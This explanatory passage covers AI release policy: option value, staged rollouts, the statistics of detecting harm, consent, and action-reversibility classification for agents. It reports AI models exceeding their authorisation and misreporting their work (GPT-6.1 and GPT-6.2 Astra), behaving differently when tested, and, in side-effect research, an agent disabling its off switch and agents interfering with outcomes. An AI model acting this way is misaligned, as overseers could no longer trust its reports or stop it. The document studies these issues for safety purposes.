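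The paper also allows for developers who are more optimistic about the risk than the regulator. Making developers pay for harm after it happens works if both sides agree about the risk, but an optimist expects to pay little and launches anyway. A tax in advance could correct for optimism only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The proposed solution is a two-step rule that doesn't require this knowledge. Where uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the number of users in a mandatory trial, then uses the results to approve general release or order withdrawal. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that developers will sometimes run such trials voluntarily, though its analysis predicts that they will let in too many users and withdraw too seldom.

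In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and that testing worked well only alongside liability for harm. In the 2026 version, testing followed by approval achieves the best outcome on its own. Both results can be correct given their assumptions, but a legislator should hesitate to drop liability because of the later one.

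Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can reverse the first release. They treat an irreversible release as a case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator either permits or forbids the system without a trial. This seems to dismiss trials too quickly. In the 1% trial, participants never recover if the system is harmful, but the trial is still worth almost twice as much as an irrevocable launch because it protects the other 99%. The same reasoning usually applies to an agent that writes to people, since withdrawing it does not recall the messages it has sent.

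The later paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that perform tolerably under every possible learning process, so that a regulator need not know which account of learning is right. It finds that the best such rule is an adaptive quota, a cap that changes as the regulator learns, whereas a simple tax on research can do badly in the worst case. This approach is more practical than choosing between Gans's account and that of Acemoglu and Lensman, since regulators rarely know how quickly developers are learning.

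The lessons of a pause may also go out of date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 model of how to pace AI development, safety knowledge loses value as systems become more capable. If half of it survives each unit of progress, only a quarter remains after two units. The paper shows that learning before further development is best if the knowledge carries over fully and research is equally productive at every stage. If stronger models make research more productive, or old lessons transfer poorly, it can be better to pause later, although developers then face the earlier hazards without protection. The 8 from waiting also depends on launching the system that people studied rather than a newer one.

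### Precaution against irreversible harm

Some statements of the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should act against serious threats before they have proof, single out irreversible harm. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that the term remains poorly defined and distinguishes two reasons for extra caution. The first is option value, meaning that people who expect to learn more should pay a premium to keep their choices open. The second is that money cannot make up for some losses, such as the extinction of a species, because they differ in kind from anything offered in exchange.

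Option value justifies a limited premium for being able to withdraw a decision. In the example, the power to withdraw is worth at most 6 to an operator whose only alternative is an irrevocable launch. If he could instead wait for a laboratory to find the truth, it is worth at most 2, because waiting already gives him 8. For most of what the hotel's agent does, this kind of premium seems the right way to think about precaution.

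This approach works less well for a patient whose medical record reaches her employer. She could accept a payment and still deny that it put anything right. Calculations like the one above need a single number for her loss, and choosing that number settles most of the question. A rule that an agent may never send such records without a person's approval avoids that choice. But the rule relies on a judgement that the harm is special, not on option value, so it would make sense even if everyone already knew the exact probability of a leak.

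Sunstein also describes the simplest difficulty for any rule about irreversible harm, which is that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. Like Arendt's argument about deeds, this sense of irreversibility gives no way to tell a trivial loss from a grave one.

The usual reply is to treat reversibility as a matter of degree. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* frames it in terms of how far the effects would fade if people stopped causing them and how far people could reverse them by trying. The withdrawal cost in the example works the same way, since a launch becomes steadily less attractive as *c* rises, with no sudden change from reversible to irreversible. This answers the difficulty for calculation, but a law needs a line somewhere, and wherever legislators draw it, some cases just either side will look much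 alike.

### The losses from waiting

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If the system is sound, an operator who waits permanently loses the first period's 10. For a hotel this loss is money, but a patient who would have had an earlier appointment may lose something more important. A rule against causing any irreversible loss, read literally, would forbid both launching and waiting.

The example already counts this loss. Compared with an irrevocable launch, waiting gives up 10 with probability 0.8, an expected loss of 8, and avoids two periods of −30 with probability 0.2, an expected saving of 12. Waiting is therefore better by 4, but this margin is easy to lose. If a rival takes half the hotel's business in the meantime, so that even a sound system yields only 5 in the second period, waiting is worth 4, the same as an irrevocable launch. The essay on option value warns that delay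 can gradually reduce the benefits or miss a key opportunity altogether.

Precaution may also discourage invention. Gans cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost implants might have injured people, but nobody can count the patients the others would have helped. A regulator who responds to complaints will tend to wait too long, because people harmed by a launch can usually be identified and complain, while those harmed by a delay seldom know it.

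A firm can make the opposite error at least as easily. A hotel notices its own lost savings every month, but much of the damage from a bad agent falls on people who may never trace it to the hotel. Both biases are plausible, and which is stronger depends on who decides. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that firms adopt too fast applies to the hotel, and the argument from invisible victims applies to the regulator.

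Concern about irreversibility may also be a disguised preference for whatever people are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes that someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she thinks both would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is about right. Without an explanation, others have reason to suspect status quo bias. For example, a regulator who opposes letting agents send more of a hotel's messages could ask whether hotels should automate less than they do now.

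Option value can provide the explanation, because one change may be harder to reverse than the other. A hotel that keeps its receptionists for another year can still replace them with an agent later. If it dismisses them and the agent fails, it may struggle to hire them again. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and risk can justify keeping the status quo, so a regulator who can point to such a difference passes their test.

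This defence lapses once no more useful information is coming, and a regulator who still wants to wait then needs another reason. It also assumes that the present arrangement is harmless. The example counts not using the system as zero, but a clinic whose overworked staff leave urgent messages unread overnight is already causing harm that nobody can undo. If the present arrangement loses 5 a period, waiting loses 5 in the first period. In the second, it yields 10 with probability 0.8 and loses another 5 with probability 0.2, an average gain of 7. The total is 2, so even an irrevocable launch, at 4, is better.

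## Releasing a system in stages

Launching an agent everywhere at once risks irreversible harm, but holding it back can also do harm. Staged release is a compromise in which the operator gives a system more users, powers or settings step by step, deciding before each step whether to proceed. This keeps some options open while people start to use the system, provided the early steps show what the later ones would do. Early steps don't reveal much about many of the harms agents can cause among people.

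### The case for small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time instead of rebuilding a whole society to a plan. Reformers know too little to get a large plan right, and if they change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. After a small reform, they can notice a mistake while it is still easy to correct. Popper thought such experiments were ordinary, and that even someone who reserves a theatre ticket is making one, since they learn a little about how far ahead to book.

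David Collingridge described the matching difficulty for technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which judged dust from untarred roads to be the most serious problem.

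The second half of this dilemma applies to software too, even though a developer can replace a model quickly. A hotel that has dismissed its receptionists can't go back as quickly, so giving up its old way of working during a trial largely defeats the purpose of the trial.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) says that most attempts to escape Collingridge's dilemma rely on better foresight. He thinks foresight is useful but cannot remove surprises, and that it draws attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens, and use the results to change both the technology and how people introduce it.

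### The parts of a staged release

Suppose a chain of 300 hotels wants an agent to write to guests about their bookings. It might plan the release like this:

| Stage | Where | What the agent may do | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hotel | Draft messages that no guest sees | No false cancellation in 3,000 drafts |
| 2 | One hotel | Send a message after a receptionist approves it | Four weeks without a false cancellation reaching a guest |
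| 3 | Ten hotels | Send up to 20 messages an hour by itself | Three months and 30,000 messages without a false cancellation |
| 4 | All 300 hotels | The same | |

In the first stage, which engineers call shadow mode, the system works on real cases but its output has no effect. They call a small live release a canary. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out rules for deciding when to keep a change an agent proposes to its own prompts, memory or tools. He thinks a live canary may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but suggests shadow mode or human approval for one that changes records or triggers outside processes. An operator can limit a canary by its share of the work, users, tools, data, running time, spending or number of actions.

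The chain also has to decide what to measure. Counting complaints can miss errors, because a guest who receives a false cancellation may book elsewhere without complaining. The chain would learn more by phoning a sample of guests, including some who cancelled, and by asking nearby hotels whether they have had unusual calls.

The operator must fix the gate, the stated condition for going on, before the results come in. Otherwise a manager who has already paid for the agent may decide afterwards that two false cancellations are tolerable. Checking repeatedly also gives a bad agent more chances to pass. If it has a 30% chance of getting through any one week without an error, and the manager widens the release after the first clean week, she has a 94% chance of widening it within eight weeks (1 − 0.7⁸). Lonkar warns against this and also distinguishes a failed test from an inconclusive one. The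 operator should keep the existing system after either, but an inconclusive test may justify collecting more evidence.

Lonkar also asks for an explicit stop condition and for someone to have explicit authority to halt the trial. In the chain's case, a night receptionist might be able to switch off the agent without telephoning head office. He adds that the agent must not change itself during the canary, because the version that moved to the next stage would then differ from the one people had watched.

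Gates can also let quality decline gradually. If each new version is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten versions can lose ten points without any of them failing a gate. Lonkar avoids this by comparing every version with the same fixed reference. An operator may replace the reference only after a separate test, and the loss allowed in that test counts towards a running total.

### What a stage can detect

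If a harm strikes each user independently with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* users is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a harm strikes 1 user in 10,000, the chance of at least one case is under 10% among 1,000 users and reaches 95% at about 30,000. The rule of three is that a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* users, where *p* is the probability that the harm strikes a given user.

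The same rule is a good argument for expanding in several stages. If a stage of *n* users shows no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many users, the expected number harmed there is then at most about (3/*n*) × *kn*, or 3*k*. Expanding tenfold after a stage with no harm could therefore harm up to about 30 people, whether that stage had 1,000 users or 100,000. Going straight from 1,000 users to a million could harm up to about 3,000.

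These figures are optimistic, partly because a harm can occur without anyone recognising it. If only one affected guest in ten tells the hotel, the chain needs 300,000 users for a 95% chance of hearing about the harm once. A harm is even harder to recognise when it already happens for other reasons. Suppose receptionists wrongly cancel 10 bookings in 10,000 and the agent wrongly cancels 11. The chain would need more than 1.6 million bookings handled by receptionists, and as many handled by the agent, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

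Errors also come in clusters. If a certain kind of repair notice confuses the agent, and one hotel in 100 uses such notices, a trial at ten hotels has a 90% chance of including none of them, however many guests those hotels have. To have a 95% chance of including one, the chain would need to run the trial at about 300 hotels, which is every hotel it owns.

Detecting slow harms takes time as well as many users. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 and takes six months on average to appear, with some cases appearing earlier and others later. If 30,000 people start using the agent on the same day, the chance of seeing a case within a week is only about 11%. The chain could compensate for the short wait by enrolling about 800,000 people. But if no case ever appears before the sixth month, adding users will not reveal the harm within a week. Receptionists gradually forgetting how to manage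 bookings by hand is a harm of this kind, and the chain may discover it only when the agent fails.

### Harms that appear only at scale

Trials on randomly chosen people are especially bad at finding harms that occur only when two users' agents interact. For example, a hotel's agent and a guest's agent might misread each other's messages and cancel and rebook the same room five times. If a trial includes a random 1% of people, both people will be using the system in only 1 pair in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). For harms that need three users, all three will be using it in only 1 group in a million. After a full release, every pair and group is exposed.

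These harms also grow faster than the number of users. Expanding a release from 1% to 10% of people multiplies the users by 10 and the exposed pairs by 100. A tenfold expansion after a stage with no observed harm could therefore produce about 300 harmed pairs, compared with 30 harmed individuals in the earlier calculation.

A rare harm is more likely to appear in a trial run by a very large developer. If 10 million people each deal with 100 others, they form 500 million pairs, and a 1% trial exposes both members of about 50,000 pairs. A harm that strikes 1 in 10,000 exposed pairs would probably appear about five times. It would still be hard to notice when each company sees only its own side of the exchange.

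Competition for something scarce can cause a different kind of error, in which the trial suggests a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose 1,000 people want 500 hotel rooms on a festival weekend, and ten of them have agents that always secure a room. The other 990 compete for 490 rooms, so their chances fall from 50% to 49.5%, a loss too small for anyone to notice. The developer sees that the agent has doubled its users' chances. Once all 1,000 people have the agent, half of them get a room, as before. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's result.

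Popper considered a related objection, that small experiments cut off from the rest of society teach nothing about society. He replied that people can run small experiments within ordinary life, under realistic conditions. His reply works well for false cancellations but poorly for the festival, because the outcome there depends on how many other people have the agent, and a small experiment can't reproduce that.

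A partial remedy is to run trials on whole communities. The developer picks some towns at random, offers the agent to everyone there, and compares them with towns that don't have it. In a chosen town, both members of nearly every pair can use the agent, and the town's average includes people who lose from competition as well as those who gain. Economists have used this design to find effects that don't show up in individual trials. In a French study published in 2013, Crépon and colleagues varied the share of eligible young jobseekers offered job-search help across 235 areas. The help made participants more likely to find stable work, but part of their gain came at the expense of jobseekers who didn't get it.

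The main drawback of releasing a system to whole towns is that each extra resident adds less information than someone from elsewhere would, because people in one town share employers, weather and local news. With *m* people in each town and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the developer must divide the total number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent people. If ρ is just 0.01, the 200,000 people in twenty towns of 10,000 provide about as much information as 2,000 independent people.

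Whole-town trials also concentrate the harm, since every hotel in a town may fail at once. Towns are a poor unit for hotel trials because most guests come from somewhere else. A developer could choose a whole region or festival instead, but would then have fewer places to compare and more people at risk in each.

### Release decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared misuse such as fake news and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each version was available to everyone, so the stages limited the model's ability, not the number of people exposed to it. OpenAI also could not take a version back once people had downloaded it. Withholding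 the full-sized model could not stop others from reproducing it, and by August two computer science graduates had trained and published their own copy.

More recent releases have limited who gets a model first. In June, McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 would go initially to a small group of partners because of the US government's concerns. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. A small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

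OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes most of the parts of a staged release. Staff could use the model only after it passed an alignment evaluation. The company also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with the previous model. After launch, automatic monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task without waiting for a person.

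The step between the first outside group and the next is less convincing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would have it "in the coming days". When a company announces the second group together with the first, the second release looks scheduled rather than dependent on the results of the first, and a few days would reveal hardly any slow harms. Learning may not have been the main purpose, however, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says that the early access was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible reason to stage a release, but it doesn't test what the model does to third parties.

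OpenAI's next decision is better evidence that a gate can stop a release. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. By shelving the model, OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

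OpenAI found the fault in a test before release, without harm to outside users. This gives some support to Acemoglu and Lensman's view that people can discover dangers without wide adoption, at least for a direct fault like exceeding instructions. But outsiders can't check how strict the release requirements were. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name.

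OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that subscribers to four ChatGPT plans had access from the launch, with tighter limits on cybersecurity help. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws, more gradually. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that a few vetted customers received it first and that other approved customers would follow over several weeks.

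The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra make the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The new fault may be much milder, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it in exchange for other improvements. Lonkar's rule would have required the company to state before testing how much worse the model's reporting could be than a fixed reference.

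### Biased evaluators

A gate is only as reliable as the measurements it uses. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns for each combination of settings, with each campaign testing ten proposed updates to an agent. Each update was equally likely to be good (a true effect of +0.25 on the agent's score) or harmful (−0.10). The gate required convincing evidence of an improvement of at least 0.05. In some campaigns, the evaluator overrated every update by a fixed amount.

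Lonkar compared a gate that trusted the evaluator with one that first calibrated it. To calibrate, an operator has a trusted procedure, such as careful human judges, score a separate sample, and estimates how generous the evaluator might be. An update then passes only if

average measured gain − sampling allowance − highest plausible generosity ≥ 0.05

| Evaluator's generosity | Measured effect of a harmful update, on average | Campaigns accepting a harmful update, uncalibrated | Campaigns accepting a harmful update, calibrated | Good updates accepted, calibrated, 5,000 observations per sample |
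|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 65.7% |

With a generosity of 0.25, the uncalibrated gate failed almost every time. The three exceptions are about as many as chance would produce, since all ten updates are good in one campaign out of 1,024. Increasing the sample size from 5,000 observations to 80,000 made no difference, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The calibrated gate avoided the error but rejected many good updates when samples were small. With 20,000 observations or more, it accepted all the good updates.

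Calibration also fails if the calibration sample differs from the cases the evaluator scores. In a further simulation, the evaluator overstated effects by 0.25 in the real test but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. A harmful update with a true effect of −0.10 therefore appeared to have an effect of −0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.10, and the calibrated gate accepted at least one harmful update in every one of the 3,000 campaigns.

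Lonkar says clearly that these experiments are artificial and do not test a working agent. The chosen numbers largely determine the result, since a harmful update passes whenever the uncorrected generosity comfortably exceeds 0.15. But the same problem could plausibly occur in real releases. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will be too high, and a calibration sample from the same laboratory may be too generous for the same reason. OpenAI's findings do not show that this misled anyone, but they make evidence from outside the laboratory more valuable. The hotel chain can check both the evaluator and the agent by telephoning real guests.

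A hotel chain may not be able to afford this testing. Under Lonkar's cautious formula, reliably judging the first update on one measure could take about 85,000 observations, most of them for calibration, if the update's true effect is 0.1 above the threshold. The hundredth update could take about 232,000, because the formula requires stricter evidence as the number of tests grows. Cheaper methods exist, but few operators could pay people to judge that many messages each time a developer changes the model.

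### Who may be experimented on

An operator who enrols 30,000 people to find a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 should expect about three of them to suffer it. Medical researchers would ask those people for informed consent, and Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same for new technology in a well-known engineering textbook.

Van de Poel thinks this goes too far. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect, and if each of them had to agree, one person could block a large benefit to everybody else. The information needed for informed consent often doesn't exist either, since finding it is the purpose of the trial. He instead proposes sixteen conditions based on the principles of medical ethics. Several of these, such as monitoring, containing risks, being willing to stop, and scaling up deliberately, describe a good staged release. He replaces individual consent with requirements that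 people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those affected can influence it and withdraw from it.

A hotel guest can benefit from most of this. The chain can tell her about the agent when she books, offer messages from a person instead, and ask what she thinks. But the third parties include the relatives who changed their plans and the stranger who lost the last room at another hotel. They don't know about the trial, so they can't influence it or leave. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, takes the word "experiment" to imply that people can withdraw if the results are unacceptable. By that standard, the stranger is not part of an experiment. Trials on whole towns make withdrawal even harder, because a resident who refuses to use the agent will still hear from her neighbours' agents.

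Collective approval is therefore the only form of consent that can cover people who do not know they are involved, and it is the condition operators are least likely to meet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to a report that McNeal cites. The government was elected, but its concern was security, and the people those customers' agents might write to had no part in the decision.

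A regulator could approve a type of trial, with limits on its size and on what the agents may do, and let hotels run their own trials within those limits. Requiring a public body to approve every hotel's trial would be unreasonable, and van de Poel's framework doesn't clearly require it. He calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it, so a bridge of a known design does not count. Hotels have long experience with human receptionists, which is another reason to treat agents differently from them. As people gained experience with agents, approval would become unnecessary.

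That experience may soon be out of date, however. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The third stage of the hotel chain's plan takes three months, so the developer could release another model before that stage ends. The chain could then keep the tested version, if the developer allows that, or repeat at least part of the trial with the new one.

Van de Poel's conditions can also conflict. He asks that vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or particularly benefit from it. Leaving out guests who are ill or speak little English protects them during the trial, but the chain learns nothing about how the agent treats them, and they first encounter it at full release. Extra protection seems better here. A receptionist could phone these guests after each message, although the chain would then be testing the agent together with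 the receptionist.

Staff are subjects too. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, partly because people do not always use technologies as engineers expect. Unlike the stranger at the other hotel, a receptionist who approves the agent's messages knows about the trial and can complain about it. But she may not feel free to withdraw if she thinks the agent will eventually replace her.

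Van de Poel treats his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a trial that fails one of them may still be acceptable. The last condition is that operators avoid irreversible harm where possible and compensate people where it occurs. The hotel chain cannot know in advance whom the agent will harm, but it can estimate how many people might be affected. Before the trial starts, it could set aside money for anyone the agent harms, including people who have never stayed at its hotels.

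## Measuring and classifying whether an action can be undone

At the second stage of the hotel chain's plan, a receptionist approves every message the agent wants to send. To save her time, the chain might require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, but it would have to identify those actions before the agent takes them. Researchers first tried, in small simulated worlds, to calculate how much an action limits what can be done afterward. Recent work on language-model agents instead sorts actions into classes in advance.

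### Penalties for closing off possibilities

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. If designers reward a robot for crossing a room quickly and forget to mention the vase in its path, the robot may well break the vase. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, because nobody can unbreak an egg. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a penalty instead of a ban. At each step the agent receives

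reward − β × *d*(current state; baseline state)

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, the robot walks round the vase because the detour costs little, but still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

The simplest choice for *d* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

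*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all *N* states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *x*, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise γ raised to the number of steps needed, with γ usually just below 1. The "max" ensures that only losses in reachability count.

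Suppose an email can be a draft, in the outgoing queue, or sent. The agent can move it between draft and queue in one step, and can send it only from the queue. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | To draft | To queue | To sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Queue | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent queues a draft, the draft state becomes slightly harder to reach (0.9 instead of 1) and the other two become easier, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If it then sends the email, it can no longer reach either earlier state, and the penalty is (0.9 + 1)/3, or about 0.63.

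The formula works less well with 200 emails. If each is either unsent or sent, and γ is set to 1 so that the number of steps doesn't matter, sending the first email makes half of all possible combinations unreachable, a penalty of 0.5. The second removes half of what remains, adding 0.25. After ten emails the total is 0.999, and the other 190 together add less than 0.001. A hotel would want the two-hundredth false cancellation to count as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback, but leave this to later work.

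Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary goals and calculates

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

*Qᵢ* is the highest future reward the agent could expect under goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Designers scale this sum and subtract a multiple of it from the main reward. If the hotel used 200 goals, one per customer for keeping that customer free of false messages, every false message would add the same amount to the penalty.

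But the hotel would then have to list what its customers care about, and both methods are meant to avoid such lists. Turner and colleagues found that they could often do without one in small grid worlds, where as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. A crate stuck in a corner blocks many things a robot might later do, whereas a customer having paid for a second room doesn't hinder the agent at all. Both penalties measure what the agent can still achieve, so they count harm to a third party only if it hampers the agent or if somebody included that person's interests.

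Reversibility is also hard to compute. Krakovna and colleagues compare every pair of states, which they say is impractical to do exactly beyond grid worlds. Other researchers have tried to learn reversibility from experience. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that estimates the probability that one state precedes another. If broken vases only ever appear after whole ones, the change is probably one-way. This method avoids listing every state, but order alone can't distinguish an irreversible change from one that nobody has tried to reverse.

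### Baselines that reward interference

The choice of baseline matters most when other people are present. The state of the world when the agent started works well as a baseline if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square and could get there equally quickly with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. Once the customer had eaten, the restaurant could never return to its starting state. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to remove the sushi before the customer could eat it, while an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

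The hotel's agent could have the same incentive. If its baseline is this morning's list of bookings, a guest who cancels her own trip moves the world away from that baseline, so the agent gets a higher reward by ignoring her request. People often make irreversible choices, and the agent should not interfere with most of them.

A second possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the guest's choice no longer adds to the penalty, because she would have cancelled anyway. But the baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, designers rewarded the agent for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it along until it broke. An intact vase differed from the baseline, so the agent kept incurring a penalty for it. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase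 back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline, and in their tests, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility then neither interfered with the sushi nor put the vase back. The baseline still depends on what doing nothing would lead to. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, doing nothing while driving on a winding road means a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

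The stepwise baseline has a more serious problem with delayed effects. Suppose a customer books elsewhere an hour after the false email. By then the email is part of the baseline, so her booking adds nothing to the penalty. To account for her response, the agent has to forecast what will follow from sending the email and from not sending it when it makes that choice. Turner and colleagues show how much a short forecast can miss. In their example, an agent that disables its off switch incurs a penalty of 1 if designers look only one step ahead. Comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual setting of γ = 0.996. The version of their agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch.

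Krakovna and colleagues could make these forecasts because they had a perfect model of their simulated worlds, but nobody has such a model of 200 customers. Without one, using a baseline that leaves people free to make their own choices also means that the agent is not penalized for the choices it provoked.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that escapes a shutdown becomes more able to pursue its goals. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape. Krakovna and colleagues found this in one of their tests, but they warn that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

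More recent work compares actions with a cautious baseline without having to calculate reachability. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let any set of evaluators, including smaller language models, score how far an action departs from that baseline.

### Classes of action

A language-model agent can write almost anything to almost anyone, so nobody can list all the states its actions might lead to. Classification is more practical because a developer can label each tool once and decide which labels require approval.

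Zhai and colleagues use four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They define idempotent actions as ones that don't change the world, such as reading a file or querying a database, and give this condition:

exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*)

An action meets the condition if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but doing it once can still change something. Marking a booking as cancelled meets the condition, as do deleting the only copy of a file and setting a flag, which the paper lists as reversible. The condition for changing nothing is exec(*a*) ≡ id. The error matters because programmers commonly use "idempotent" for operations that are safe to repeat. If a developer labels the hotel's cancellation tool idempotent in that sense, a system that follows the paper's rules will conclude that a cancellation never needs undoing.

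Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.9. They infer that, on average, at least a tenth of the agent's actions will be hard or impossible to undo. This holds if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but sending email could make up 1% of its actions or 99%.

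Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and attach a default policy to each. The hotel examples here are illustrations.

| Class | Condition | Default policy | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Read a booking |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify | Edit a private note after saving a copy |
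| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Order linen with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Refund the wrong customer |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation | Email a guest's details to a stranger |

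R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords, service availability and physical objects. If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. An unknown tool counts as R4.

A tool's class can depend on the instructions the agent gives it. Waghmare and Sufi allow a lower class only for a narrow, clearly identified use. For example, a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so the first word is not enough to justify a lower class. An operator can also lower an action to R1 by saving a copy first, but a copy can never lower the class of a disclosure. If the copy fails, the original class applies.

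### Searching for an inverse

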